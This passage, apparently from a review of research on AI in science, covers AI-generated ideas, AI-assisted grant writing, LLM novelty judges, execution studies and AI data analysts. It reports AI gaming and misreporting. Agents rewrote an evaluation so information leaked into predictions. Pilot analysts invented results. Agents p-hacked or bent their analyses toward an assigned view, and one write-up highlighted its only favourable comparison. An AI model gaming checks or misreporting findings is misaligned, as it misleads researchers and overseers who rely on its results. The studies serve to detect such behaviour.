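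The design probably exaggerates the difference, however. Anyone asked to find gaps across six abstracts will naturally think about connecting them. The human authors instead started from failed experiments, arguments with colleagues and whatever equipment they had, and a program reconstructed the reading list afterwards. The preference for bridges remained when Chen and colleagues tried other prompts and when they gave two models summaries of the full papers, but the task still began with a small set of papers. The human ideas had also survived peer review, which may filter out proposals to combine A with B, while the AI ideas were first attempts.

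### AI use in US grant applications

If researchers adopt such ideas, or let a model rewrite their own, applications to funding agencies should start to look more alike. Qian, Wen and colleagues tested this on US federal grants in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026. They obtained about 5,700 confidential applications from two large universities, including the rejected ones, and added the public records of 131,000 awards. All the grants had start dates from 2021 to 2025 and came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, or the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences.

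Nobody had recorded which applicants used AI, so Qian and colleagues estimated AI use from word frequencies. They took abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 summarize each one in bullet points and then write a new abstract from them. They used the originals to model word frequencies in human sentences, P, and the rewrites to model those in AI sentences, Q. For any later abstract, they estimated the share of AI sentences as the α for which the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ best fitted the text. Estimated use rose sharply from 2023 and split into two clusters, one near zero and the other around 10% to 15% of sentences.

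They then measured how distinctive each abstract was by its average distance in meaning from everything the same agency had funded the year before. Abstracts with more AI text were less distinctive at both agencies, among applications as well as awards. Awards at the 75th percentile of AI use ranked lower in distinctiveness than those at the 25th, by about five percentile points at NSF and four at NIH.

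At NIH, the same increase in AI use was associated with a success rate about four percentage points higher. Funded projects also produced about 5% more papers, but Qian and colleagues found no significant increase in papers among the 5% most cited in their field. At NSF, AI use had no significant relation to either funding or publications. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) reports that the difference between the agencies persisted when the team looked only at biomedical research, so subject matter alone does not explain it. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian says the team can only speculate about the reason. One possibility is that NIH reviewers reward incremental projects that will clearly yield papers, and that AI drafting helps an application match that preference.

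Qian and colleagues compared each investigator's applications with the same investigator's other applications. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that AI users were more conventional or more successful scientists to begin with, but not the possibility that a scientist uses AI differently for different applications. Someone might have ChatGPT draft a proposal for a routine follow-up project, which has a good chance of funding and resembles earlier awards, and write the risky proposal without AI. That would produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect. Establishing cause would require offering AI help to a random half of applicants.

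The study also measures the text of abstracts, which is only loosely tied to the ideas in them. Rewriting by a language model pulls prose towards standard phrasing, so an abstract could become more similar to last year's awards while the science stayed the same. An applicant who got the whole idea from a chatbot but wrote it up alone would count as a non-user. Qian and colleagues counted citations up to November 2025 for grants that began in 2023 or 2024, which is early to look for influential work. The drop in distinctiveness is consistent enough across four datasets to take seriously. The claim that AI is making the *ideas* more conventional is plausible but needs better evidence.

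### LLM judges against experts

In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) tested LLM judges on research questions, which are simpler to compare than full proposals. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that a pipeline of language models reconstructed from 746 recent and well-cited computer-science papers. Six models read the earlier works behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Two LLM judges then scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well each addressed a gap in the literature.

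For 50 cases, two human experts also compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. They judged only non-obviousness.

| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Authors' question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

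Part of this gap comes from the scoring format. The judges compared one human question with the highest-scoring of five AI questions. If all six were equally good and the scores were random, with no ties, the best AI question would still win five times in six, or 83%. So the scores alone do not prove that the judges favour AI work. The experts' verdicts are stronger evidence, because experts should have tended to like the highest-scoring AI question if it really was the least obvious of the five, and they clearly preferred the human question.

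The experts said that many AI questions were framed as research gaps but were narrow, often a small change to one background paper. The judges could detect this when asked directly. On a separate 0-to-3 scale for how closely a question was tied to its source (lower is better), Gemini gave the authors' questions 0.47 on average and the models' best questions between 1.00 and 1.55. Apparently, Gemini did not count narrowness against a question when scoring novelty.

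Sinhahajari and colleagues also tested whether a simple measure of distance in meaning would identify the narrow questions. The result was the opposite of what they would need, because the authors' questions were closer to the background papers than the AI questions were. This is another reason for caution about the grant study, which used a related measure. A bold question about a familiar subject may well be close in meaning to the existing literature.

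The benchmark RINoBench covers whole ideas. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built it from 2022 and 2023 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers still scored novelty explicitly in those years. They kept 1,381 papers on which the reviewers' scores differed by at most one point, used a model to condense each paper into a short idea, and converted the reviewers' average into a score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven models then scored 277 of the ideas, with access to the abstracts of about 25 related papers.

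The models did very badly. Schopf and Färber scored them with macro-averaged F1, which combines the share of ideas in each category that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that category, and weights all five categories equally. GPT-5 came first with 17.2 out of 100, while picking a number from 1 to 5 at random would score about 18. Nearly all the predictions were 3s and 4s, and no model correctly identified any of the 15 ideas that reviewers had called not novel. Schopf and Färber seem too generous in taking some comfort from the average error of about one point, because answering 3 every time on this test set gives an average error of 0.86, lower than the best models' 0.93.

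The models' written justifications were much better than their scores. Another language model judged that GPT-5's explanations covered 90% of what the reviewers had said about the familiar parts of an idea and 86% of what they had said about the new parts, and contained almost nothing made up. So the models listed the right considerations but gave the wrong scores. A reader who finds such an explanation convincing has learned very little about whether the verdict is correct, which makes it a fairly pure example of a justification that does not depend on the conclusion.

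These ideas are from 2022 and 2023, so a later model's training data may include how they turned out, which could distort its judgments of what was new at the time. The models tested are also no longer the strongest, but *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) repeated the exercise with newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and their main error was again to avoid both ends of the scale.

### Verdicts that change with the prompt

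In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges agree with themselves. They used submissions to ICLR 2026, which are too recent for the judges to have seen the reviews in training. The novel ideas came from accepted papers in the top tenth of their area, where most reviewers had praised the originality and none had disputed it. The less novel ideas came from rejected papers in the bottom tenth, where most reviewers had disputed the originality and none had praised it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated a third group, with only the name of a research area as input and one attempt at a novel idea. They assumed that these AI ideas were all less novel than those from the accepted papers.

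To test that assumption where it was most likely to fail, they had a computer science professor compare 30 pairs blind, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong. The professor chose the human idea in all 30.

Six judges, from GPT-5.1 to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided which idea in each pair was more novel, under six versions of the instructions. One version told the judge that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On pairs that included an AI idea, this change cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. At least one of the two verdicts on each of those changed pairs must be wrong, regardless of the professor or any assumption about AI ideas.

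No version of the prompt was best for every judge, and a judge that was steady on human ideas could become very unsteady on AI ones. When both ideas were human, this change shifted GPT-5.4 by about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21. When a pair included an AI idea, GPT-5.4 shifted more than Claude. Most developers validate judges on published papers, so they may learn little about how a judge will treat the output of an idea generator.

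The usual remedies helped little. Giving the judge related abstracts improved accuracy for only some models, by at most 16 points, and sometimes lowered it. One judge correctly labeled a combination of two concepts as novel, but rejected it as a mere combination after being given a separate paper on each concept. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the standard setup and cost ten times as much, even though it had unlimited web searches and a very high reasoning budget. Two purpose-built novelty checkers did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

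This instability creates a forking-paths problem for developers too. To evaluate a new idea generator, they have to choose a judge, a prompt and a rule for ties, and each choice is easy to defend. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared the ideas of a stronger and a weaker model, changing only the prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of the wins by up to 29 percentage points. Even a developer who tries only one prompt may therefore have a result that another reasonable prompt would have reversed. Claims that a new system produces more novel ideas deserve little weight if they rest on one judge and one prompt.

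### The best of a hundred ideas

Suppose a system generates 100 ideas and an LLM judge picks the winner. Express the judge's score J and an expert's score E in standard deviations from their averages, and let both follow a normal distribution jointly, with a correlation of 0.35. This is the ceiling that Bao and colleagues found for the judges they tested. Then

E = 0.35 × J + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with J. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning idea looks outstanding to the judge. The expert's expected score for it is 0.35 × 2.5, or about 0.9.

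Using the judge is still worthwhile. An idea 0.9 standard deviations above average is better than about four in five of the others, while a random pick would, on average, be no better than average. But there is roughly an 18% chance that the expert would rate the winner below average, and the judge's score overstates the winner's quality by 1.6 standard deviations.

Generating more ideas widens this gap. With 10,000 ideas, the winner's expected score from the judge rises to about 3.9, while its expected score from the expert rises only to about 1.3. Most of the extra effort finds ideas that happen to suit the judge's quirks. If the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the expert's, about the best in recent studies, the winner of 100 ideas would have an expected score of 1.5 from the expert.

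A judge's score is therefore reasonable to use for choosing an idea, but it is a bad measure of how good the chosen idea is. The simplest correction is to have someone else score the chosen idea without seeing the first score. A second language model is a poor choice because its errors are likely to resemble those of the first. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) tested models on real grant applications and found that their overall scores had an average correlation of 0.34 with one another, but only 0.22 with human reviewers' scores.

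### Judging methods that do better

The most encouraging results are recent and come from ratings that cover more than novelty. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated ideas from 12 fields on six qualities, including novelty, importance and soundness. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, at 0.43. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals from nine systems. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.56, and those of the three best LLM judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59.

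Both papers conclude that the judges are about as good as experts. That slightly overstates the judges' performance in the second paper, because the average of two experts is less noisy than either one. If two experts correlate at 0.56, a third expert who correlates at 0.56 with each would correlate at about 0.56 ÷ √0.78 = 0.63 with their average, which is slightly higher than the best judge's correlation.

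A more important reservation is that both samples mixed the output of several systems. A judge can do well on such a sample by recognising which systems are weak, which is easier than ranking a hundred ideas from the same system. Each paper also introduces an idea generator and uses LLM judges to show that it works, so the generator's developers had an interest in finding the judges reliable. Still, the trend with model strength is consistent with better models making better judges, and the 0.35 ceiling comes from models more than a year old.

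On average, LLM judges assess novelty better when they compare two ideas than when they score each one separately. Bao and colleagues found that separate scores were barely better than chance at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would call more novel, partly because many scores were nearly identical. Direct comparison raised accuracy to between 53% and 61%, though the judges' answers changed when the question was reworded in a logically equivalent way. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about originality in roughly 72% of comparisons between an AI idea and a published one. Sternlicht and colleagues found direct comparison more stable than single verdicts only when both ideas came from humans, so it helps less with the AI-generated ideas that developers most need to check.

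In Bao and colleagues' tests, judges trained on experts' own ratings beat off-the-shelf ones by up to 27%. Narrow questions also seem to help. "Does this stay too close to one paper?", like the other source-bound questions in RQ-Bench, is easier to answer correctly than "Is this novel?" For a developer who must rely on a general-purpose judge, the easiest safeguard is to run several reasonable prompts, present each pair in both orders and publish all the results, including those where the new system loses.

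## What happens when the ideas are carried out

Raters can only guess whether an idea will work until someone runs the experiment. Few researchers have tested AI-generated ideas this way at scale, because a single idea can take weeks. In the main study with human researchers, from 2025, Si and colleagues paid other people to turn ideas from their earlier ratings study into finished projects.

### The 2025 execution study

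Forty-three researchers completed a project. Each named the topics they preferred, and Si and colleagues assigned them a random idea on one of those topics without saying whether a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written it. Nineteen received human ideas and 24 AI ideas. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and produce a paper of at least four pages. They spent 103 hours on average, for $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, then read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews. The table shows the average scores before and after execution.

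| Score (1–10) | Human ideas | AI ideas | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas started clearly ahead but finished behind. Their scores fell significantly more on all four measures, even after a correction for multiple comparisons (p between .001 and .025).

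If each review is treated as a data point, the human projects scored significantly higher than the AI projects on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall score, though not on novelty. If each project is treated as one data point, no difference is significant (p between .18 and .59). The second analysis is more trustworthy because four reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about where good ideas come from. So the AI ideas lost their lead, but the study does not establish that the human ideas were better. Neither group did well. On the review form, an overall score of 4 means that a paper is not good enough for a major conference, and 3 is a clear rejection.

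The fall is probably somewhat inflated. The 24 AI ideas in this study started with higher ratings for expected effectiveness than the AI ideas in the original study as a whole (6.00 against about 5.5), while the 19 human ideas started a little lower (4.83 against 5.13). Ideas that happened to get generous first reviewers tend to score lower with the next ones. If the averages from the whole original study are used as the starting points, the extra fall for AI ideas shrinks to about 1.0 on effectiveness and to between 0.7 and 1.2 on the overall score, which is still a large difference on these scales.

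Initial ratings also barely predicted which projects would turn out well. Within each group, the correlations between ideas' scores before and after execution ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and with so few projects, none was distinguishable from zero.

### What the reviewers and executors found

Before execution, reviewers often judged an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. After execution, reviewers commented on the actual results of almost every project. The AI idea "Empathetic Cascading Networks" turned out to be not much better than a basic prompt asking for empathy, and another AI method needed a lot of computing. Reviewers also complained much more than before about missing comparisons and unsuitable metrics. They could have spotted some of these problems in the original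 plans, which listed the comparisons and metrics, but people seem to read a results section more critically than an experiment plan.

The executors could not alter an idea's core method, but they could change the experiments around it, and they made about three changes per project for both human and AI ideas. One AI plan called for an ethics dataset that does not exist. Six AI plans called for human raters, such as native speakers of several languages, and the executors used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. In one of these projects, the plan to use native speakers was a major reason for reviewers' early excitement, and a later reviewer marked the project down for having no human evaluation, which seems unfair to the idea. When Si and colleagues excluded all six projects, the scores of AI ideas still fell more than those of human ideas, by nearly the same margin as before.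 Reviewers also found that the executors had followed the human and AI proposals about equally faithfully (6.5 and 6.4 out of 10).

Some differences between the groups are harder to dismiss. People worked an average of 113 hours on human ideas and 94 on AI ideas. Si and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, but people may also put more time into projects that are going well. Of the 66 people who began, 23 did not finish. One had an idea too vague to carry out, and the others gave personal reasons. Someone with a hopeless project may find a personal reason to stop, and if that happened more often with AI ideas, the true fall was larger than the measured one.

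All the ideas were about prompting, and the model that wrote them dates from 2024. Ideas from newer models may well show a fall too, but not necessarily one of the same size.

### Why good proposals disappoint

A proposal contains claims that nobody can check by reading it, for instance that a method will beat a simple alternative by enough to matter. The reader has to guess, and a fluent motivation raises the guess. Suppose a project deserves a 7 if its method works and a 3 if it does not. A reader who thinks it has a 60% chance of working gives it 5.4. If only 20% of such methods work, the average score after execution is 3.8. (These numbers are invented, but the resulting drop of 1.6 is close to what happened to the AI ideas.)

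Selection makes the drop larger, because ideas reach the top of any pool partly by being overrated. But the LLM judge in the 2024 system was barely better than chance, so its tournament can't explain much of the drop. The selection seems more likely to have happened during training. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards text that reads well to someone who won't run the experiment. Human researchers have also seen attractive methods fail, and probably avoid proposing some of them for that reason. The execution study did not test either explanation.

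A more recent experiment shows how little a well-written motivation can reveal. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose changes to working machine-learning programs. For half of the ideas, they asked for a change that the model expected to make the score *worse*, written up with the reasons a supporter would give. For one of these, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the penalty on large weights ten times stronger in a program that identifies dog breeds. It gave the reasonable argument that this would suit a classifier with many correlated features and few examples per breed. Although the model was supposed to believe the change harmful, the score went up when the change was tried.

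### Scoring ideas by later papers

Paying someone for 100 hours per idea is too expensive for routine use, so several groups have looked for cheaper outcomes. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, score a proposal by its resemblance to papers that came out after it. A program finds the ten most similar later papers, an LLM judge rates how well each one matches, and the proposal keeps its best rating:

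score(P) = max over later papers p of match(P, p).

Researchers trained small open models on machine-learning conference papers from 2024 and tested them against papers from 2025. Training raised the score of the best model, Qwen2.5-14B, from 63.0 to 69.7. Experts compared the model's proposals with ones reconstructed from published papers and preferred each kind 25 times, with ten ties.

However, much of the forecast was already in the prompt, because each test question came from a 2025 paper and so revealed what somebody had chosen to study. The untrained model still scored 62.6 when given this question without background papers. The measure also favours mainstream work, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because an original idea that nobody pursues scores badly however good it is.

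A coding agent also carried out two of the proposals. One has a model try several styles of reasoning on a problem and keep the answer from the style whose attempts agree most. The abstract reports a 4.17% accuracy gain on MATH, a set of competition problems. The method solved 50 of 100 problems, while the standard method, a majority vote over five attempts, solved 48. The new method needed about 14 calls to the model per problem, nearly three times as many as the majority vote. It tied with the majority vote on a second benchmark and solved four fewer problems on a third, so it solved two fewer of the 300 problems overall.

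The other proposal was a way to merge several specialised models into one. The abstract describes "consistent improvements", but the appendix shows that some existing method did as well or better on most measures. The implementations do show that the proposals were specific enough to run, but a reader of the abstract would think the experiments had confirmed the ideas, when the results were mixed. Highlighting the one favourable comparison out of three is the kind of selective reporting that inflates false positives.

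*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scores an idea by the citations and venue of the most successful later paper that it resembles. Among 200 ideas from Llama 3.3 70B, those generated with access to related papers scored 2.5 times as high as those generated without it, but an LLM judge rated the two groups almost identically (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10). Among the ideas generated with related papers, those that the judge rated more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29).

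Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be true, but this correlation is weak evidence for it, since even a perfect judge of novelty would give high marks to ideas that resemble few papers. The model may also have seen some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate, because the later papers start in June 2023 and its training data ran until December 2023. Jiang mistakenly treats these six months as a safety margin.

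Vagueness also helps, because a broad idea resembles more papers than a precise one. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* that Qwen2.5 models scored above GPT-4.1 on a similar test and also made broader forecasts, but the researchers could not tell how much of the advantage came from breadth. An idea that matches a successful paper also gets credit for work that another team did. In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,947 conference papers by the kind of idea behind them, and every cluster of rejected papers fitted one of the same 15 patterns as the successful ones. The kind of idea is therefore a rather weak guide to whether a paper will succeed. The researchers built an idea generator from these patterns but have tested it only with automated judges.

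### Running and predicting experiments automatically

In machine learning, a program can often run the experiment itself. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns hundreds of written ideas into code and runs them in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 proposed ideas for two tasks, were given the results and proposed more, for up to ten rounds. When the task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems, this process raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the best student result in a Stanford course (68.8%). When the task was to train a small language model faster, it cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, compared with 2.1 minutes for the best human solution.

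The typical idea did not help. On the mathematics task, ideas that changed the algorithm averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, depending on the model, which is worse than the unchanged program. The system succeeded because it could try hundreds of ideas that failed and build on the few that worked. Luck probably explains some of the 21-point improvement, because the 69.4% is the best of hundreds of results on the same validation problems, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. Nobody has yet tested whether the winning methods work on other data or at a larger scale.

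Si and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward a smaller model for ideas that performed well when tested. The model's average idea improved but its best idea did not, so the training helped little if the goal was to find one breakthrough. On the language-model task, two simple tweaks accounted for 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch by the end of training, up from 51 at the start.

Even these experiments are expensive, so it would help to know in advance which ones to run. Bansal and colleagues tested this with current models on 288 ideas for eight small data-science tasks. Among ideas meant to improve the score, 88% of those from Claude Fable 5.1 did so, compared with 62% from GPT-6 Astra and 52% from Kimi K3. The starting programs were mediocre, which left plenty of room for improvement, and each idea was tested only once. These rates are not comparable with those in the 2025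 study, where an idea had to support a whole paper, but they show that an idea's chance of working differs greatly between models released in the same year.

Five models then predicted the new score from the idea and the code. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual changes. If the predicted and actual changes both follow a normal distribution, the idea it ranks highest should deliver about √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the truly best idea. These predictions were a far better guide than the ratings in the execution study. However, the test was somewhat easier than real use would be, because half of the ideas had been written to fail, and an agent choosing among its own sincere suggestions would be comparing ideas closer in quality. The models did not show any sign of favouring their own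 ideas.

Records of earlier experiments improve a model's predictions more than extra reasoning does. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. Showing Claude Opus 5 the results of past experiments on the same system raised the average rank correlation between its predictions and the outcomes from 0.51 to 0.77. In a comparison of 13 models in one setting, the weakest model with records (0.64) predicted outcomes better than the strongest without them (0.62). Raising one model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest added only 0.04. The records included changes that made things worse, which published papers seldom report.

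### Ideas that anyone can check

In mathematics, a test can be decisive. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only polynomials. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if that determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. One can check a proposed counterexample by multiplying out the determinant to confirm that all the variables cancel, then finding two different inputs that give the same output, which no map can undo. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that this one is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

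The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took more work to check. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, The Decoder, May 2026).

Neither result depends on the story told about it. The Jacobian counterexample would be just as good if the model had tried a million others first, or had found it through a muddled line of thought, or had written a terrible explanation to go with it. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a map that is not a counterexample has practically no chance of passing the check, so a pass is overwhelming evidence however the search went. The mathematicians had also fixed the question decades before the answer,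 which rules out HARKing. (The check says nothing about how often AI ideas in mathematics fail, since the failures rarely make the news.)

Trying many ideas and keeping those that pass a test becomes unreliable when the test makes mistakes. Suppose a system tries 500 ideas, ten of which work, and the test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The test will pass about eight good ideas and 24 or 25 bad ones, so about three quarters of the apparent successes are false. Testing the winners again on fresh data leaves about six good ideas and one bad one. Repetition solves most of the problem when errors are random and tests are easy to repeat, but in much of biology and social science a single repetition can take months. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) points out that a computer can't work out the answers to many of these questions either. It is a collection of laboratory experiments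 whose results stay hidden until a model has committed to a prediction.

Repeating an experiment does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. While Si and colleagues were developing their automated system, models several times changed the program so that information about upcoming words leaked into the predictions. Such a leak would lower the measured error in every repetition without improving the language model. The team understood the task well enough to recognize the cheating, and they rewrote the evaluation to block it.

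A questionnaire about political hostility or a small model used in place of a large one can mislead in the same way, without such an obvious sign. Automated weak-to-strong experiments are also indirect tests, because a weak model supervising a stronger one stands in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. In these fields someone has to argue that the score reflects what it is supposed to measure, and a language model can write that argument whether or not its conclusion is true.

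## Experiments that give AI analysts a preferred conclusion

Readers can seldom tell from a finished analysis whether the analyst wanted a particular answer. With AI analysts, experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the preference themselves. They give many copies of one model the same data and question, vary what the prompt says about the expected or desired answer, and compare the conclusions. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from the integrity to base conclusions only on the evidence. Two groups of agents running on the same model have the same ability, so a consistent difference between their conclusions must come from the prompt.

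### Human teams with the same data

Social scientists first ran many-analyst studies with people, giving independent teams the same dataset and hypothesis and letting each choose its own analysis. In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). In 2022, Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) adds that the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in these teams' verdicts.

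It is less clear how much the researchers' own opinions mattered. Both original studies found only a weak link between what analysts believed beforehand and what they reported. But Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the immigration data in 2026 and found that anti-immigration teams tended to report that immigration reduces support for welfare, while pro-immigration teams tended to report the opposite. For each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the two camps' estimates of the change in support differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. Experimenters can assign a view to a language model with one paragraph of text, but they can't assign political views to researchers at random, so the two camps may also have differed in training or discipline.

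### Expecting support and searching for it

Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts three hypotheses to test. The first was the red-card question, with the original data. The second was that AI assistance makes programmers slower, tested with data from a randomised trial. The third was that people who watch more television news hold policy positions that fit their ideology more closely, tested with American election surveys going back to 1948. For each hypothesis, every analyst had to estimate the same quantity, so results could not differ merely because one analyst reported an odds ratio and another a difference in risk. The analysts were otherwise free to decide how to clean the data, which controls and model to use, and whether the evidence supported the hypothesis.

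The AI analysts were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, and each worked under five sets of instructions. The neutral version asked for a rigorous analysis. The sceptical version added that the hypothesis was probably false, and the enthusiastic version added that it was probably true. Two confirmation-seeking versions told the analyst to look for specifications that favoured the hypothesis. The milder one asked it to stay within conventional practice, while the stronger one openly encouraged something like p-hacking.

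Across 4,946 runs, the strongest confirmation-seeking instructions produced verdicts of "supported" more often than the sceptical ones did, by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 for the programming trial. The sceptical and enthusiastic instructions differed only modestly from each other, even though the enthusiastic prompt also mentioned an upcoming submission to a leading journal. On the red-card and programming questions, different models given the same instructions often produced quite different rates of support, so a researcher who tries several models has one more analytic choice that could change the result.

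An LLM auditor then read every run's full transcript, including code and intermediate output, and rejected a third of the runs. A check like this was necessary because in pilot runs some analysts had invented their results and others had recited the published red-card findings from memory. The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the sceptical, neutral and enthusiastic instructions, 53% under the milder confirmation-seeking version and 57% under the stronger one. The runs that passed still leaned towards support, though less than the full set did.

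Under the strongest instructions, the auditor rejected 84% of the runs by Qwen3 Coder but only 32% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku may have searched less, or its searches may have looked more respectable to the auditor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lower rejection rate therefore does not show that Haiku is the more trustworthy analyst. Bertran and colleagues consider how to evaluate such auditors an open question.

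The experiment also measures instruction-following more than self-deception. The confirmation-seeking prompts presented the task as exploring the strongest case in the data, so an analyst that reported support was partly doing what the user asked. The harm comes when someone publishes the report without disclosing the prompt.

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, from February 2026, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues ran 640 sessions to test whether different kinds of request would make coding agents inflate their estimates. According to Miao and colleagues, both this study and the one by Bertran's team found that explicit prompting could get the agents to inflate estimates as a p-hacker would, whereas ordinary requests and hints about direction produced only modest shifts. Modest shifts can still change a conclusion. An estimate 1.8 standard errors from zero is not significant at the 5% level,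 but it becomes significant if it grows by a tenth and the standard error stays the same.

### From a stated belief to a reported finding

Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief could have a much larger effect. They chose four questions on which scientists disagree: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question, they wrote short descriptions of two scientists with opposing views and assigned one to each agent. They didn't ask for a particular result in either description, and they ended both with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Twenty agents per view worked on each question, 160 in total, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

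Each agent worked in ten rounds and fitted ten specifications in each. It began every round after the first by explaining what it would change based on the results so far. After the tenth round, it chose one of its 100 specifications as its main finding.

On immigration, the pro-immigration agents' estimates were on average 2.0 percentage points higher than the anti-immigration agents', a gap 72% as large as the one between the human camps. The agents differed much more than the humans in statistical significance. The average Z statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) differed by 5.7 between the two groups of agents and by 0.6 between the human camps. Because readers and journals give so much weight to significance, this difference may matter more than the gap in the estimates.

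The agents' findings also followed their assigned beliefs on the other three questions. On immigration, the gap appeared again when the agents ran on Codex with GPT-5.4 and when Miao and colleagues fixed in advance which quantity to estimate. A smaller gap of 0.8 points remained after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship with attitudes to welfare. A biased agent can probably shift its result further with real data, because different specifications then give consistently different answers and not just different noise.

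In the logs, the two camps' average estimates were nearly identical in the first round, even though the agents had already read their descriptions. The averages then moved steadily apart as the agents reacted to their own results.

For example, two agents had each run simple regressions that pooled all the countries and found small, mostly negative relationships between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent read these as evidence that immigration lowers support. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the pooled approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to add country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself over time.

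The objection is a good one. Countries with many immigrants differ from countries with few in many ways, and a careful reviewer might ask for the same correction. The bias is that only the agent whose assigned view the result contradicted looked for a flaw. Yet the correction was more likely to hurt the pro-immigration case than to help it. Across all the specifications that the agents logged, those with country fixed effects had lower odds of a positive estimate (an odds ratio of 0.75). So the agent could have reached its assigned view without knowing which choices would support it, just by doubting unwelcome results and building on welcome ones.

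Over the ten rounds, the two camps came to favour different methods. The dataset has two reasonable measures of immigration, a stock (the share of residents born abroad) and a flow (based on net migration). Stocks mostly gave negative estimates and flows mostly positive ones. Compared with anti-immigration agents, pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using flows and about 40% lower odds of using stocks.

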